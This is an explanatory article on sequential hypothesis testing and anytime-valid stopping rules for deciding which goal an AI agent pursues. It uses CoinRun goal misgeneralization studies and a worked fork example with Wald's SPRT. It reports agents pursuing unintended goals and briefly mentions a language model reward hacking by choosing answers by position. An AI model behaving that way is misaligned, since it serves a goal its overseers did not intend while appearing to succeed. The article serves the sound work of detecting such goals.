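# Sequential hypothesis tests and anytime-valid stopping rules for deciding which goal an agent pursues

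## Goal hypotheses and the behaviour they predict

In a sequential hypothesis test, the tester decides after each observation whether to stop and give a verdict or collect more evidence. Abraham Wald developed the first general theory of these tests in the 1940s, and statisticians have since built versions whose error guarantees hold no matter when the tester stops. The tests also suit the newer problem of working out which goal is being pursued by an AI agent, a trained program that picks one action after another. Reading the goal from the program's internal numbers is still hard, so an observer relies mostly on behaviour and needs a way to tell when they have seen enough.

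Nearly all of the theory of sequential testing comes from statistics, and few people have used it to infer an agent's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field has no established way to reliably attribute goals to language model agents.

### One training record, two goals

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, the score that a reinforcement-learning agent learns to increase by trial and error.

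In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" had produced the same behaviour throughout training, so only the new levels could distinguish them. In this failure, usually called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent missed the coin and reached the end, and found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this much rarer.

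*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. This definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or to want anything. A goal hypothesis, the claim that an agent pursues one stated goal, is safest read the same way, as a claim about behaviour.

Moving the coin does not sharply separate the two goals, because an agent running to the right bumps into coins on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. They thought the small difference might reflect only skill at staying alive, and they watched the trained agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind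 it. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, and the agent's reward hardly changed.

An agent that runs to the end might be pursuing either of two unintended goals, moving right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these by making the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Arghal and colleagues built a comparable situation for a language-model agent that moved through a grid towards a goal square. Two equally short paths led there, and one held a useless key. An agent whose only goal was to reach the square would have no reason to prefer either path, but this one picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

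Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a level as non-distinguishing if every way of acting that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one, and as (possibly) distinguishing otherwise. In two of their three grid worlds, ordinary training kept producing agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough. So an observer cannot assume that an agent has the intended goal just because its training included a few distinguishing levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in any environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a language-model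 case in which the correct answer to every training question was at position A, and the trained model chose answers by position.

### From a goal to probabilities

To test a goal hypothesis such as "the agent wants the coin", an observer needs a behaviour model, a rule that turns the hypothesis into a probability for each action in each situation. A model that allowed only perfect play would be useless, since a single mistake would refute every goal. The usual choice is the Boltzmann rule, which allows for mistakes but makes them less likely the more value they lose. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the rule in its common form, where the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value.

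$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ to an agent with goal $g$, including the value of what the action leads to later. The competence parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks actions that serve its goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The choice probabilities depend only on β times the differences in value, so doubling all the values and halving β leaves them unchanged. Two hypotheses that differ only in this way predict the same behaviour, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

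*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) traces the Boltzmann rule to work by Luce in 1959. Its use for inferring goals from actions owes much to cognitive science, particularly *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). That paper infers an agent's goal by inverting a model of how the agent plans. The agents in the study moved through small mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each step carried a small penalty until the agent arrived, so a good plan was a short path, and the model had agents choose steps by the Boltzmann rule. Bayes' rule then gives each goal a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed steps under that goal.

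Sixteen people watched animations of such paths and rated how likely each goal was as the agent moved. When the shortest routes to A and B ran together around an obstacle, people rated the two goals about equally likely until the agent had passed the obstacle and its next step showed which goal it was pursuing. When the obstacle had a gap that gave a shorter route to B, people lowered their ratings of B earlier if the agent walked around the gap instead of through it. The behaviour model captures this because it assigns a probability to the step the agent could have taken but did not. The experiment measured how people judge goals. It cannot show that real agents follow the rule, because Baker and colleagues drew the paths themselves.

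One argument for the rule is that it assumes little. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it as the most spread-out (maximum-entropy) distribution of choices that reaches a given average value; tolerating a larger shortfall makes β smaller. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that random noise cannot represent all the ways people fall short. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the rule with a model of agents that plan only a limited distance ahead.

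Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some direct evidence for trained agents. They trained 108 small networks to reach objects of a given colour and shape in a maze, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which, if either, it reached first. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing one object over another using the difference between their scores, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. On pairs not used to fit the scores, the object with the higher score was the one chosen more often 89.73% of the time. This measure tests only the direction of a preference, not its strength, so a model that gave a probability of 0.6 where the agent's true rate was 0.95 would pass. The result is still better than one might have guessed, because nothing in the training forced the agents'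 choices among unfamiliar objects to follow a consistent ranking.

Langosco and colleagues also used a related rule, under which the probability of a whole path increases exponentially with the reward it earns. In a small grid world, they compared a path's probability under a mixture of possible goals with its probability under a mixture of goalless policies. The resulting probability that the path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that ran competently to the wrong place and 0.0674 for a policy that had broken down. They did not do this for CoinRun, and they warn that the calculation soon becomes intractable as environments grow.

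### The fork example

A much smaller case is enough to show how the tests work. In each trial, an agent stands at a fork with a coin in one arm and the exit in the other. The observer shuffles the sides so that a habit of turning left cannot be mistaken for a goal. The trial ends when the agent takes an arm, and the agent learns nothing from one trial to the next. The numbers in this worked example are invented.

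A coin-seeking agent values the coin arm at 1 and the exit arm at 0. An exit-seeking agent reverses these values. With β = ln 4 (about 1.39), the Boltzmann rule gives the coin-seeking agent a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of taking the coin arm and the exit-seeking agent a probability of 0.2. The observer knows β in this example, but rarely does in practice.

The null hypothesis, or null, is the one a test may reject, and the alternative is the rival it is compared with. In the fork example, the null is "coin" and the alternative is "exit", unless stated otherwise. This matches CoinRun, where the designers intended the agent to pursue the coin and the worry is that it pursues something else. The roles are not symmetric, because failing to reject "coin" does not show that the agent seeks coins.

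The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observed actions under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. With "exit" on top and "coin" below, each exit choice multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each coin choice multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Large values count against the null. An agent that goes exit, exit, coin, exit, exit takes the ratio through 4, 16, 4, 16 and 64. The order makes no difference to where it ends up. After any number of trials the ratio is

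$$4^{\,(\text{exit choices}) - (\text{coin choices})}$$

so the observer need only keep track of which arm leads and by how much.

Real evidence can be much weaker than a trial at the fork. Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that did turn back for coins, and it collected the moved coin in 71.70% of levels, against 59.13% for the agent that ran to the end. Suppose these two rates serve as the behaviour models for "coin" and "exit", and an observer records only whether the agent got the coin. A missed coin then multiplies the ratio by 0.4087/0.2830, about 1.44, and a collected coin multiplies it by about 0.82. If the agent seeks the exit, the average logarithm of these factors implies that about 23 levels of CoinRun supply as much evidence as one trial at the fork. Most of the loss comes from recording only whether the agent got the coin, because an observer would learn much more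 from whether it walks back for a coin it has passed.

### Errors, and when to stop

A test can make two kinds of error. A false rejection (a Type I error in statistics) occurs when the observer rejects a goal hypothesis that is true, for example by mistaking a coin-seeking agent for an exit-seeker at the fork. A missed rejection (a Type II error) occurs when the observer fails to reject a goal hypothesis that is false, for example by mistaking an exit-seeker for a coin-seeker. The probabilities the observer is willing to allow for these errors are α for a false rejection and δ for a missed one. Which error matters more depends on the use. A false rejection may waste a good agent and its training, whereas a missed rejection may put an agent with the wrong goal to work.

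The standard way to control both error rates is to fix the number of trials beforehand. Suppose the observer runs ten trials and rejects "coin" if the agent takes the exit arm at least five times. A coin-seeking agent does that with probability 0.033, so this is the chance of a false rejection. An exit-seeking agent takes the exit arm fewer than five times with probability 0.006, which is the chance of failing to reject "coin" when the agent is seeking the exit. These error rates are low enough for many purposes.

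A fixed run of ten trials can be longer or shorter than the observer needs. If the first five choices are all exits, which happens about a third of the time with an exit-seeking agent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), the other five trials cannot change the verdict. If the agent ends on five exits and five coins, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the record favours neither goal, yet the rule still rejects "coin". An observer would surely want a few more trials in that case. Evidence may become decisive early or late, as it did in the mazes of Baker and colleagues, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be.

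Trials also take time and money. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, or 27,600 episodes per agent. This is cheap in a toy maze, but it would be expensive if each episode were a long task for a large language model or if a person had to check the result. Running a fixed number of episodes per pair is also inefficient, because a strong preference becomes clear within a handful of episodes, while a weak one may still be unclear after 100.

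A sequential test therefore replaces a fixed number of trials with a stopping rule, which is a rule for deciding from the observations so far whether to stop. "Stop after ten trials" is a simple example. "Stop as soon as one arm leads by three" can end the test after three trials, but sets no upper limit. Under the second rule, the agent's choices determine the number of trials, so error probabilities calculated for exactly ten trials no longer apply.

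## What goes wrong when an ordinary test is checked repeatedly

The ten-trial rule at the fork is an ordinary significance test, and statisticians usually report the result of such a test as a p-value. This is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the agent takes the exit arm five times in ten, the p-value for "coin" is 0.033, the same number as the rule's chance of a false rejection. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, write the guarantee behind the p-value $p_n$, calculated after $n$ observations, as

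$$P_0(p_n \le s) \le s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability if the null is true. An observer who rejects when $p_n$ is at most α therefore makes a false rejection with probability at most α. But the inequality holds for each $n$ separately. It protects an observer who chooses $n$ in advance and looks once, and it gives no protection to one who calculates a p-value after every trial and stops at the first small one. As Balsubramani (2020), in *p-value peeking and estimating extrema*, points out, that observer in effect reports the smallest p-value so far, which can only go down.

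Suppose the observer at the fork computes a p-value after each trial, for up to ten trials, and rejects "coin" as soon as one is 0.05 or less. The chance of falsely rejecting "coin" is 0.081, compared with 0.033 if the observer checks only once, after the tenth trial. About half of the 0.081 comes from the second trial. A coin-seeking agent takes the exit on both of the first two trials with probability 0.04, and the observer then stops without seeing what it would have done next.

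People check tests repeatedly without meaning to cheat. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. They also quote a researcher who later disowned her own well-known finding. She recalled that checking along the way "seemed like saving money".

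### How fast the error grows

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly the error builds up. Statisticians already knew that a test repeated indefinitely will eventually reject a true null hypothesis, but not whether, say, 50 looks would raise the error rate much. The table shows the error rates for a normally distributed measurement tested at the 5% level after each equal batch of data. The figures are as printed in Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978).

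| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false rejection 40% of the time. Ten looks at the same growing record produce one only 19% of the time because their results are correlated. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the correlation between the standardised results at two looks as the square root of the ratio of the smaller amount of data to the larger. Results after 100 and 101 observations are almost identical, whereas results after 100 and 10,000 have a correlation of only 0.1. Each hundredfold increase in data therefore adds at least one nearly independent chance of rejecting a true null, and an observer who never stops gets infinitely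 many such chances.

The law of the iterated logarithm makes this exact. Balsubramani and Ramdas (2015), in *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, explain it with a fair coin that scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Write $S_n$ for the total after $n$ tosses. It is then certain, in the sense that any other outcome has probability zero, that

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{S_n}{\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}} = 1$$

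However long the tossing goes on, the total keeps coming back close to the curve $\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}$. An ordinary 5% test rejects fairness when the total is more than $1.96\sqrt{n}$ from zero. The curve divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which grows without limit, so the curve eventually exceeds $1.96\sqrt{n}$ and any other fixed multiple of $\sqrt{n}$. A fair coin is therefore certain to fail the test at some point. The same holds at the fork, with the number of exits minus a fifth of the number of trials in place of $S_n$.

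The curve grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$. It passes $1.96\sqrt{n}$ at about 920 tosses, but passes $3\sqrt{n}$ only at about $10^{39}$. A stricter fixed cutoff therefore only postpones the false rejection, though possibly for longer than any test will run. Because the growth is so slow, a proper repair need not raise the cutoff much. Balsubramani and Ramdas show that a cutoff that grows like $\sqrt{n\ln\ln n}$ can control the error at all times, and the extra factor $\sqrt{\ln\ln n}$ is still below 2 at $10^{20}$ observations.

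The false-rejection rates in the table hold even if, as many Bayesians believe, a stopping rule should not change how anyone interprets the data.

### Sharing out α over planned looks

The first widely used fix came from clinical trials, where waiting for the last patient can be unethical. In a group-sequential design, the investigators fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one, so that the total chance of a false rejection is α. The simplest way is to divide α equally, which for five looks means testing at 1% each time. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024) explain in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* that this is safe because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But it is stricter than necessary, because the looks share data. Pocock allowed for the overlap and found that five looks could each use a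 level of 1.58%, and ten looks 1.06%. An observer at the fork who planned five looks, the first after ten trials, would need six exits in those ten trials, instead of five, to reject "coin".

Pocock applied the rule to a comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The difference would have been significant at 5% in a single test, but it did not reach the 1.58% level, and Pocock judged it interesting but inconclusive.

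O'Brien and Fleming proposed a different division, with very strict early looks. DeMets and Lan compare the two designs for five looks. Pocock's cutoff is 2.41 standard errors every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's cutoff at look $k$ is

$$2.04\sqrt{5/k}$$

which gives 4.56 at the first look, 3.23 at the second and 2.04 at the last. Since 2.04 is close to the usual 1.96, a trial that runs its full course loses little by having looked early. One trial protocol, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, used this design for three analyses, and the planned number of patients rose only from 546 to 560. The design suits an observer who distrusts early data, and Pocock's suits one who badly wants to stop early if the effect is large.

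Both designs assume equally spaced looks, but committees do not always space them equally. DeMets and Lan describe a trial of the drug propranolol in 3,837 heart-attack patients. It stopped almost a year early, after the sixth of seven planned analyses, when the test statistic reached 2.82 against a cutoff of 2.23. Critics pointed out that the monitoring board had met by the calendar rather than after equal numbers of deaths, and asked what would have happened if it had called an extra meeting.

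Lan and DeMets introduced alpha spending, in which investigators choose in advance a function α(t) that rises from 0 to α as the fraction $t$ of the planned data goes from 0 to 1. At each look, they may spend the amount by which α(t) has risen since the previous look, so they need not fix the number or timing of looks. With α at 5%, a function that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's design allows about 0.6% to be spent by the halfway point, and one that approximates Pocock's allows about 3.1%. Investigators could abuse the method by timing their looks according to the results so far. DeMets and Lan report that a determined abuser could double the error rate, but that with the usual functions even deliberate timing does little more harm than could easily arise by accident.

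Alpha spending still needs a planned total to define $t$, but someone monitoring a deployed agent has no last trial to plan for. Bax and colleagues note that α cannot be divided equally among an unlimited number of looks. Spending a fixed fraction of the remaining α at each look is possible, but the levels shrink towards zero. With 10% of the remainder spent at each look and α at 5%, the first look gets 0.5% and the fiftieth about 0.003%. Bax and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring several significant looks before stopping, which allows a looser level at each. E-processes are a more general solution and need neither a schedule nor a maximum. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulations with a look after every 10 survey respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values gave false rejections far more than 5% of the time, while an anytime-valid test stayed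 below 5%.

### A repeated test of another agent's behaviour

In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019, first presented in 2015), Albrecht and Ramamoorthy designed a significance test for an agent that must work out how another agent behaves. The null hypothesis is that the other agent follows one particular policy, a rule that gives each action a probability given everything that has happened so far. A goal hypothesis combined with a behaviour model yields such a policy, so "coin" with β = ln 4 would qualify, although the policies they tested did not come from goals. Because they name no alternative hypothesis, the test can reject a policy before anyone has thought of a better one.

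At every time step, the algorithm records the other agent's action and also draws an action at random from the hypothesised policy in the same situation. This builds up a real record and a simulated one. Score functions then measure how well each record fits the policy, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried three:

- The first takes the probability of the chosen action, divides it by the probability of the likeliest action, and averages over all steps. At the fork, under "coin", a coin choice scores 1 and an exit choice 0.25, so a coin-seeking agent averages 0.85 and an exit-seeking agent 0.4.
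- The second compares the probability of the chosen action with the probabilities of actions the policy would typically produce.
- The third compares how often the agent has taken each action overall with the average probability the policy gave it.

The test statistic is the real record's score minus the simulated record's score, averaged over the steps so far and the score functions in use. To estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, the algorithm simulates more records from the policy (50 in the main experiments) and compares each with the first simulated record. It fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the resulting differences. It divides the curve's height at the real difference by its peak height, treats the result as a p-value, and rejects the policy if that value is below 0.01.

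That ratio of densities is only a substitute for a true p-value, which is an area under the tails of the curve. For a symmetrical bell curve, the ratio falls below 0.01 at about 3.03 standard deviations from the peak, and the tails beyond that hold about 0.24% of the probability. If the fitted curve were exact, each check would be about four times stricter than the stated 1%. But 50 simulated records contain very little information about tails that far out, so the result there depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

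In their first experiments, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, with agents that had 2, 10 or 20 actions and chose among them with randomly generated probabilities that changed from step to step. The hypothesised policy was correct in half of the interactions. Accuracy was often close to 100% and generally did not fall as the number of actions grew. It was very poor for wrong policies when the third score was used alone, because over a long run every random policy takes each action about equally often. The same problem arises at the fork if the observer shuffles the sides and records only "left" and "right". Coin-seeking and exit-seeking agents then both go left half the time, so the third score cannot distinguish them.

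The second set of experiments used agents that adapted to each other in 78 two-player games. The test still did well when the policy was correct, but its results were mixed when the policy was wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this to the testing agent's own behaviour. Some of the other agents were decision trees whose next action depended on the testing agent's earlier actions, so the testing agent never observed branches that its play didn't trigger. If the true and hypothesised trees differed only in those branches, no amount of observation could distinguish them. CoinRun's training levels, where the coin never moved, had the same problem. Detection improved a great deal for the trees when the testing agent acted at random. It stayed relatively low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks could have almost identical action probabilities.

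Each of these accuracies is the share of time steps at which the verdict was correct. That measure suits an agent that can revise its verdict at every step, but it is not the chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis. If the p-value dipped below 0.01 for 50 of the 10,000 steps in every interaction with a correct policy and then recovered, accuracy on those interactions would be 99.5%, yet an observer who stopped at the first rejection would reject the correct policy every time. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't limit this risk, because it shows only that the test statistic eventually follows a normal distribution, which describes a single late step rather than the most extreme value over all steps. The argument also treats the terms from different steps as independent, which is hard to accept when each term is computed from all the earlier actions.

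An observer who wanted to stop at the first rejection could divide the 1% level equally among the 10,000 looks. Each look would then be tested at a level of one in a million, and 50 simulated records are far too few to check whether a result is that extreme.

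## Wald's sequential test between two goals

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test has no alternative hypothesis, so it relies on p-values, and every extra look at the data makes a false rejection more likely. An observer who can name a rival goal can track the likelihood ratio between the two goals instead. The same two thresholds then limit the error rates however many times the observer looks.

Abraham Wald devised this method at the Statistical Research Group, which assisted the US war effort from Columbia University. According to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), the group also included Milton Friedman, Harold Hotelling and Leonard Savage, with W. Allen Wallis as director of research. Friedman and Wallis had encountered the problem of when to stop sampling, and Wald's solution made it cheaper to inspect manufactured goods. The government restricted the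 work until Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) appeared in a journal, and a US government catalogue lists a reprint as "No longer restricted". At Bletchley Park, Alan Turing had independently developed a similar method for deciding whether to analyse different Enigma messages together. His work stayed secret until the early 1980s.

### A ratio and two thresholds

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, the observer first picks a lower threshold $A$ below 1 and an upper threshold $B$ above 1. The likelihood ratio Λ starts at 1. After each action, the observer multiplies Λ by the probability of that action under the alternative and divides it by the action's probability under the null. If Λ is $B$ or more, the observer stops and accepts the alternative. If Λ is $A$ or less, the observer stops and accepts the null. Otherwise the observer runs another trial.

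"Accept" has a narrow meaning here: the observer prefers one hypothesis to a single named rival.

The thresholds limit both errors, by a short argument that *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives in full. Consider every possible record of actions that ends in rejection of the null. In each of them Λ is at least $B$, so the record is at least $B$ times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Adding up the probabilities of all these records gives

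$$P_1(\text{reject}) \ge B \cdot P_0(\text{reject})$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are probabilities under the null and the alternative. Statisticians call this step a change of measure, because it converts a probability under one hypothesis into a bound on a probability under the other. Write α\* and δ\* for the test's true rates of false and missed rejection. Then $P_0(\text{reject})$ is α\*, and if the test is certain to end, $P_1(\text{reject})$ is 1 − δ\*. The same argument applied to the records that end in acceptance of the null gives a second bound:

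$$\alpha^* \le \frac{1-\delta^*}{B} \le \frac{1}{B}, \qquad \delta^* \le A(1-\alpha^*) \le A$$

The number of looks appears nowhere in the argument, which is why looking after every trial does no harm. (The bound of $1/B$ is an instance of a more general result called Ville's inequality.)

To choose thresholds for permitted error rates α and δ, Wald treated the first inequality in each pair as an equality and solved for $A$ and $B$:

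$$B = \frac{1-\delta}{\alpha}, \qquad A = \frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

These would be exact if Λ always landed on a threshold, but the last action usually carries it past, an excess called overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that overshoot is why Wald's thresholds guarantee only that the two true error rates sum to at most α + δ. One of the rates can therefore exceed its own limit.

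This happens at the fork if the observer allows 5% false rejections and 20% missed ones. Wald's thresholds are then 16 and about 0.21. Each choice changes Λ by a factor of 4, so the test stops when either arm leads by two. A coin-seeking agent has a 1/17 chance, or 5.9%, of getting two exits ahead before it gets two coins ahead, which exceeds the 5% limit. The missed-rejection rate is also 5.9%, well below the 20% limit. An observer who must keep to each limit separately can use $B = 1/\alpha$ and $A = \delta$, which keep both error rates within their limits however far Λ overshoots a threshold. These thresholds are 20 and 0.2, so the test rejects "coin" only when the exit arm leads by three. Fischer and Ramdas note that two software packages for the SPRT nevertheless use Wald's approximate values.

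### The fork with 5% errors

Suppose the observer allows a 5% chance of each error. Wald's thresholds are then 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. A lead of two exits gives only Λ = 16, but a lead of three gives Λ = 64, which passes the threshold of 19. The test therefore stops as soon as one arm leads by three. The safe thresholds of 20 and 1/20 give the same rule.

The true error rate follows from the argument above. Every record that ends in rejection has Λ equal to 64 exactly, so the inequality becomes an equality with 64 in place of $B$:

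$$64\,\alpha^* = 1 - \delta^*$$

The two goals mirror each other at the fork, so α\* = δ\*. This gives 65α\* = 1 and an error rate of 1/65, or about 1.5%, in each direction.

The observer was willing to accept a 5% error rate, so the overshoot from 19 to 64 makes the test more accurate than necessary and requires extra trials. Randomising is one way to use the full 5%, though few people would want to defend a verdict that depended on a random draw. If the observer chooses at random beforehand, requiring a lead of two with probability 0.79 and a lead of three otherwise, the error rate is almost exactly 5% and the mean length falls to 3.3 trials.

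Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the waste in another way. A one-sided version of the test can reject "coin" at 20 but never accepts it. When Λ is 16, one more exit would raise it to 64, though only 20 is needed. If the observer counts that exit as reaching only 20, a coin choice can lower Λ to 15 instead of 4 without changing its average under "coin", since 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 15 = 16. After a coin choice, the adjusted test then rejects "coin" at the next exit, where the original would need two more. In simulations with normally distributed data and a 5% error limit, this adjustment shortened the one-sided test by 3.4% to 11.8% on average. Their two-sided version kept both error rates within their limits and needed fewer observations than Wald's thresholds in every simulation. Older approximations by David Siegmund did even better in a simple normal case, and Fischer and Ramdas recommend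 using them where they are reliable.

### How many trials the test takes

The mean length comes from a result known as Wald's equation. Suppose $Y_1, Y_2, \ldots$ are independent quantities with the same distribution, and an observer adds them up until some stopping rule ends the process at trial $N$. If $N$ has a finite mean, then

$$E[Y_1 + \dots + Y_N] = E[N]\cdot E[Y_1]$$

This holds even though the stopping rule depends on the values observed, because the decision to run trial $n$ depends only on the trials before it. Each trial therefore has the same expected value when it begins, however selectively the observer stops.

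For the SPRT, $Y$ is the logarithm of the factor by which one action multiplies Λ. Its mean when the alternative is true is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_a P_1(a)\,\ln\frac{P_1(a)}{P_0(a)}$$

which is the average log-likelihood ratio gained per observation. The mean length is then the average of ln Λ at the end of the test divided by $D$. If the null is true, the same calculation works with the two hypotheses exchanged.

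An exit-seeking agent gains ln 4 with probability 0.8 and loses it with probability 0.2, so $D$ is 0.6 ln 4, or about 0.83. At the end, ln Λ is 3 ln 4 with probability 64/65 and −3 ln 4 with probability 1/65. Therefore

$$E[N] = \frac{3\ln 4\,\left(\tfrac{64}{65}-\tfrac{1}{65}\right)}{0.6 \ln 4} = \frac{3 \times 63/65}{0.6} \approx 4.85 \text{ trials}$$

The figure is the same for a coin-seeking agent. If Λ had stopped exactly at 19 or 1/19, with 5% errors, the figure would have been 3.2 trials, so overshoot accounts for about a third of the test's length. Its share is smaller when the thresholds are further apart. Gary Lorden proved in 1970 that the average overshoot of a boundary on the log scale is at most the mean square of the positive steps divided by the mean step (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). At the fork, this bound is 1.33 ln 4, or about 2.2 trials' worth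 of evidence, however strict the test.

An observer could instead fix an odd number of trials and side with the majority. The error rate is 5.8% with five trials and 3.3% with seven, so keeping it below 5% takes seven. Matching the SPRT's 1.5% takes eleven trials, because nine give 2.0% and eleven give 1.2%. The SPRT therefore uses less than half as many trials on average as a fixed test of similar accuracy. An observer can get part of that saving without Wald's theory by planning eleven trials but stopping once one arm has six choices. This always gives the same verdict as the full eleven and takes 7.5 trials on average.

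The saving is similar when the evidence is weaker. The CoinRun observer records only whether the agent got the moved coin, and uses Armstrong and colleagues' two collection rates as behaviour models. With 5% errors and an agent that seeks the exit, Wald's approximation gives a mean of about 73 levels, or slightly more with overshoot, compared with about 150 for a fixed test.

These are averages, and the SPRT has no upper limit on its length. The MIT notes prove that the chance of a run lasting more than $n$ trials shrinks at least geometrically as $n$ grows. At the fork, whichever goal the agent has, 52% of runs end at the third trial, and 52% of the remaining runs end at each later odd-numbered trial. About 2.5% last more than eleven trials.

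### Why no test is shorter on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that an SPRT with true error rates α\* and δ\* needs the fewest observations on average among all tests, sequential or not, whose error rates are no larger. This holds both when the null is true and when the alternative is true. An observer therefore cannot shorten the average test for exit-seekers by lengthening it for coin-seekers without allowing more errors.

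The theorem requires the observations to be independent and identically distributed under each hypothesis, with both distributions fully known. Bartroff and Tartakovsky add that the error rates must sum to less than 1 and that the thresholds must produce those rates exactly. The theorem therefore establishes that the fork test is the best test with error rates of 1/65, but not that it is the best with error rates of 5%, as the lottery between leads of two and three shows.

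*Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), from the same MIT course, proves the theorem through a different problem, in which the observer starts with a prior probability $p$ that the agent seeks the coin. Each trial adds a fixed loss, each kind of wrong verdict adds its own fixed loss, and the observer wants to minimise the expected total.

1. Any complete plan for testing has an expected cost that is a straight-line function of $p$. The cost of the best plan that continues for at least one more trial is the lower edge of many such lines, so it is concave: it never dips and rises again. This means that if continuing is ever worthwhile, it is worthwhile over a single range of $p$. Below that range the observer should reject "coin", and above it accept "coin".
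2. After $n$ trials, the probability of "coin" has changed from $p$ to $p/(p + (1-p)\Lambda_n)$. Because the trials are independent and alike, the past affects the future only through this number, and the same range applies at every trial. Its two ends correspond to two fixed values of Λ, so the cheapest plan is an SPRT.
3. The reverse also holds. For any thresholds on either side of 1, there are costs and losses that make that SPRT the cheapest plan, and they exist for some $p$ as close to 0 or to 1 as one likes.
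4. Now take a rival test with no larger error rates. It cannot be cheaper overall, and its errors cost no more, so any disadvantage has to lie in the number of trials. When $p$ is close to 1, nearly all the weight is on coin-seeking agents, so the rival must take at least as long on them. When $p$ is close to 0, the same follows for exit-seeking agents.

The prior and the costs are only tools for the proof, and neither appears in the theorem.

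### When actions depend on earlier actions

At the fork the agent learns nothing from one trial to the next, but most agents are not so simple. Suppose a coin-seeking agent is partly sated after taking a coin, so that it takes the coin arm with probability 0.6 on the next trial instead of 0.8, while an exit-seeking agent behaves as before. The observer then uses each action's probability given the history:

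$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P_1(a_t \mid \text{history before } t)}{P_0(a_t \mid \text{history before } t)}$$

For the sequence coin, coin, exit, exit, the factors are 0.2/0.8, 0.2/0.6, 0.8/0.4 and 0.8/0.2, and their product is 2/3. Treating the trials as independent would give 1. The history can include the situations the agent faced as well as its actions. If the environment responds to actions in the same way whatever the agent's goal, the probabilities of those situations cancel in the ratio.

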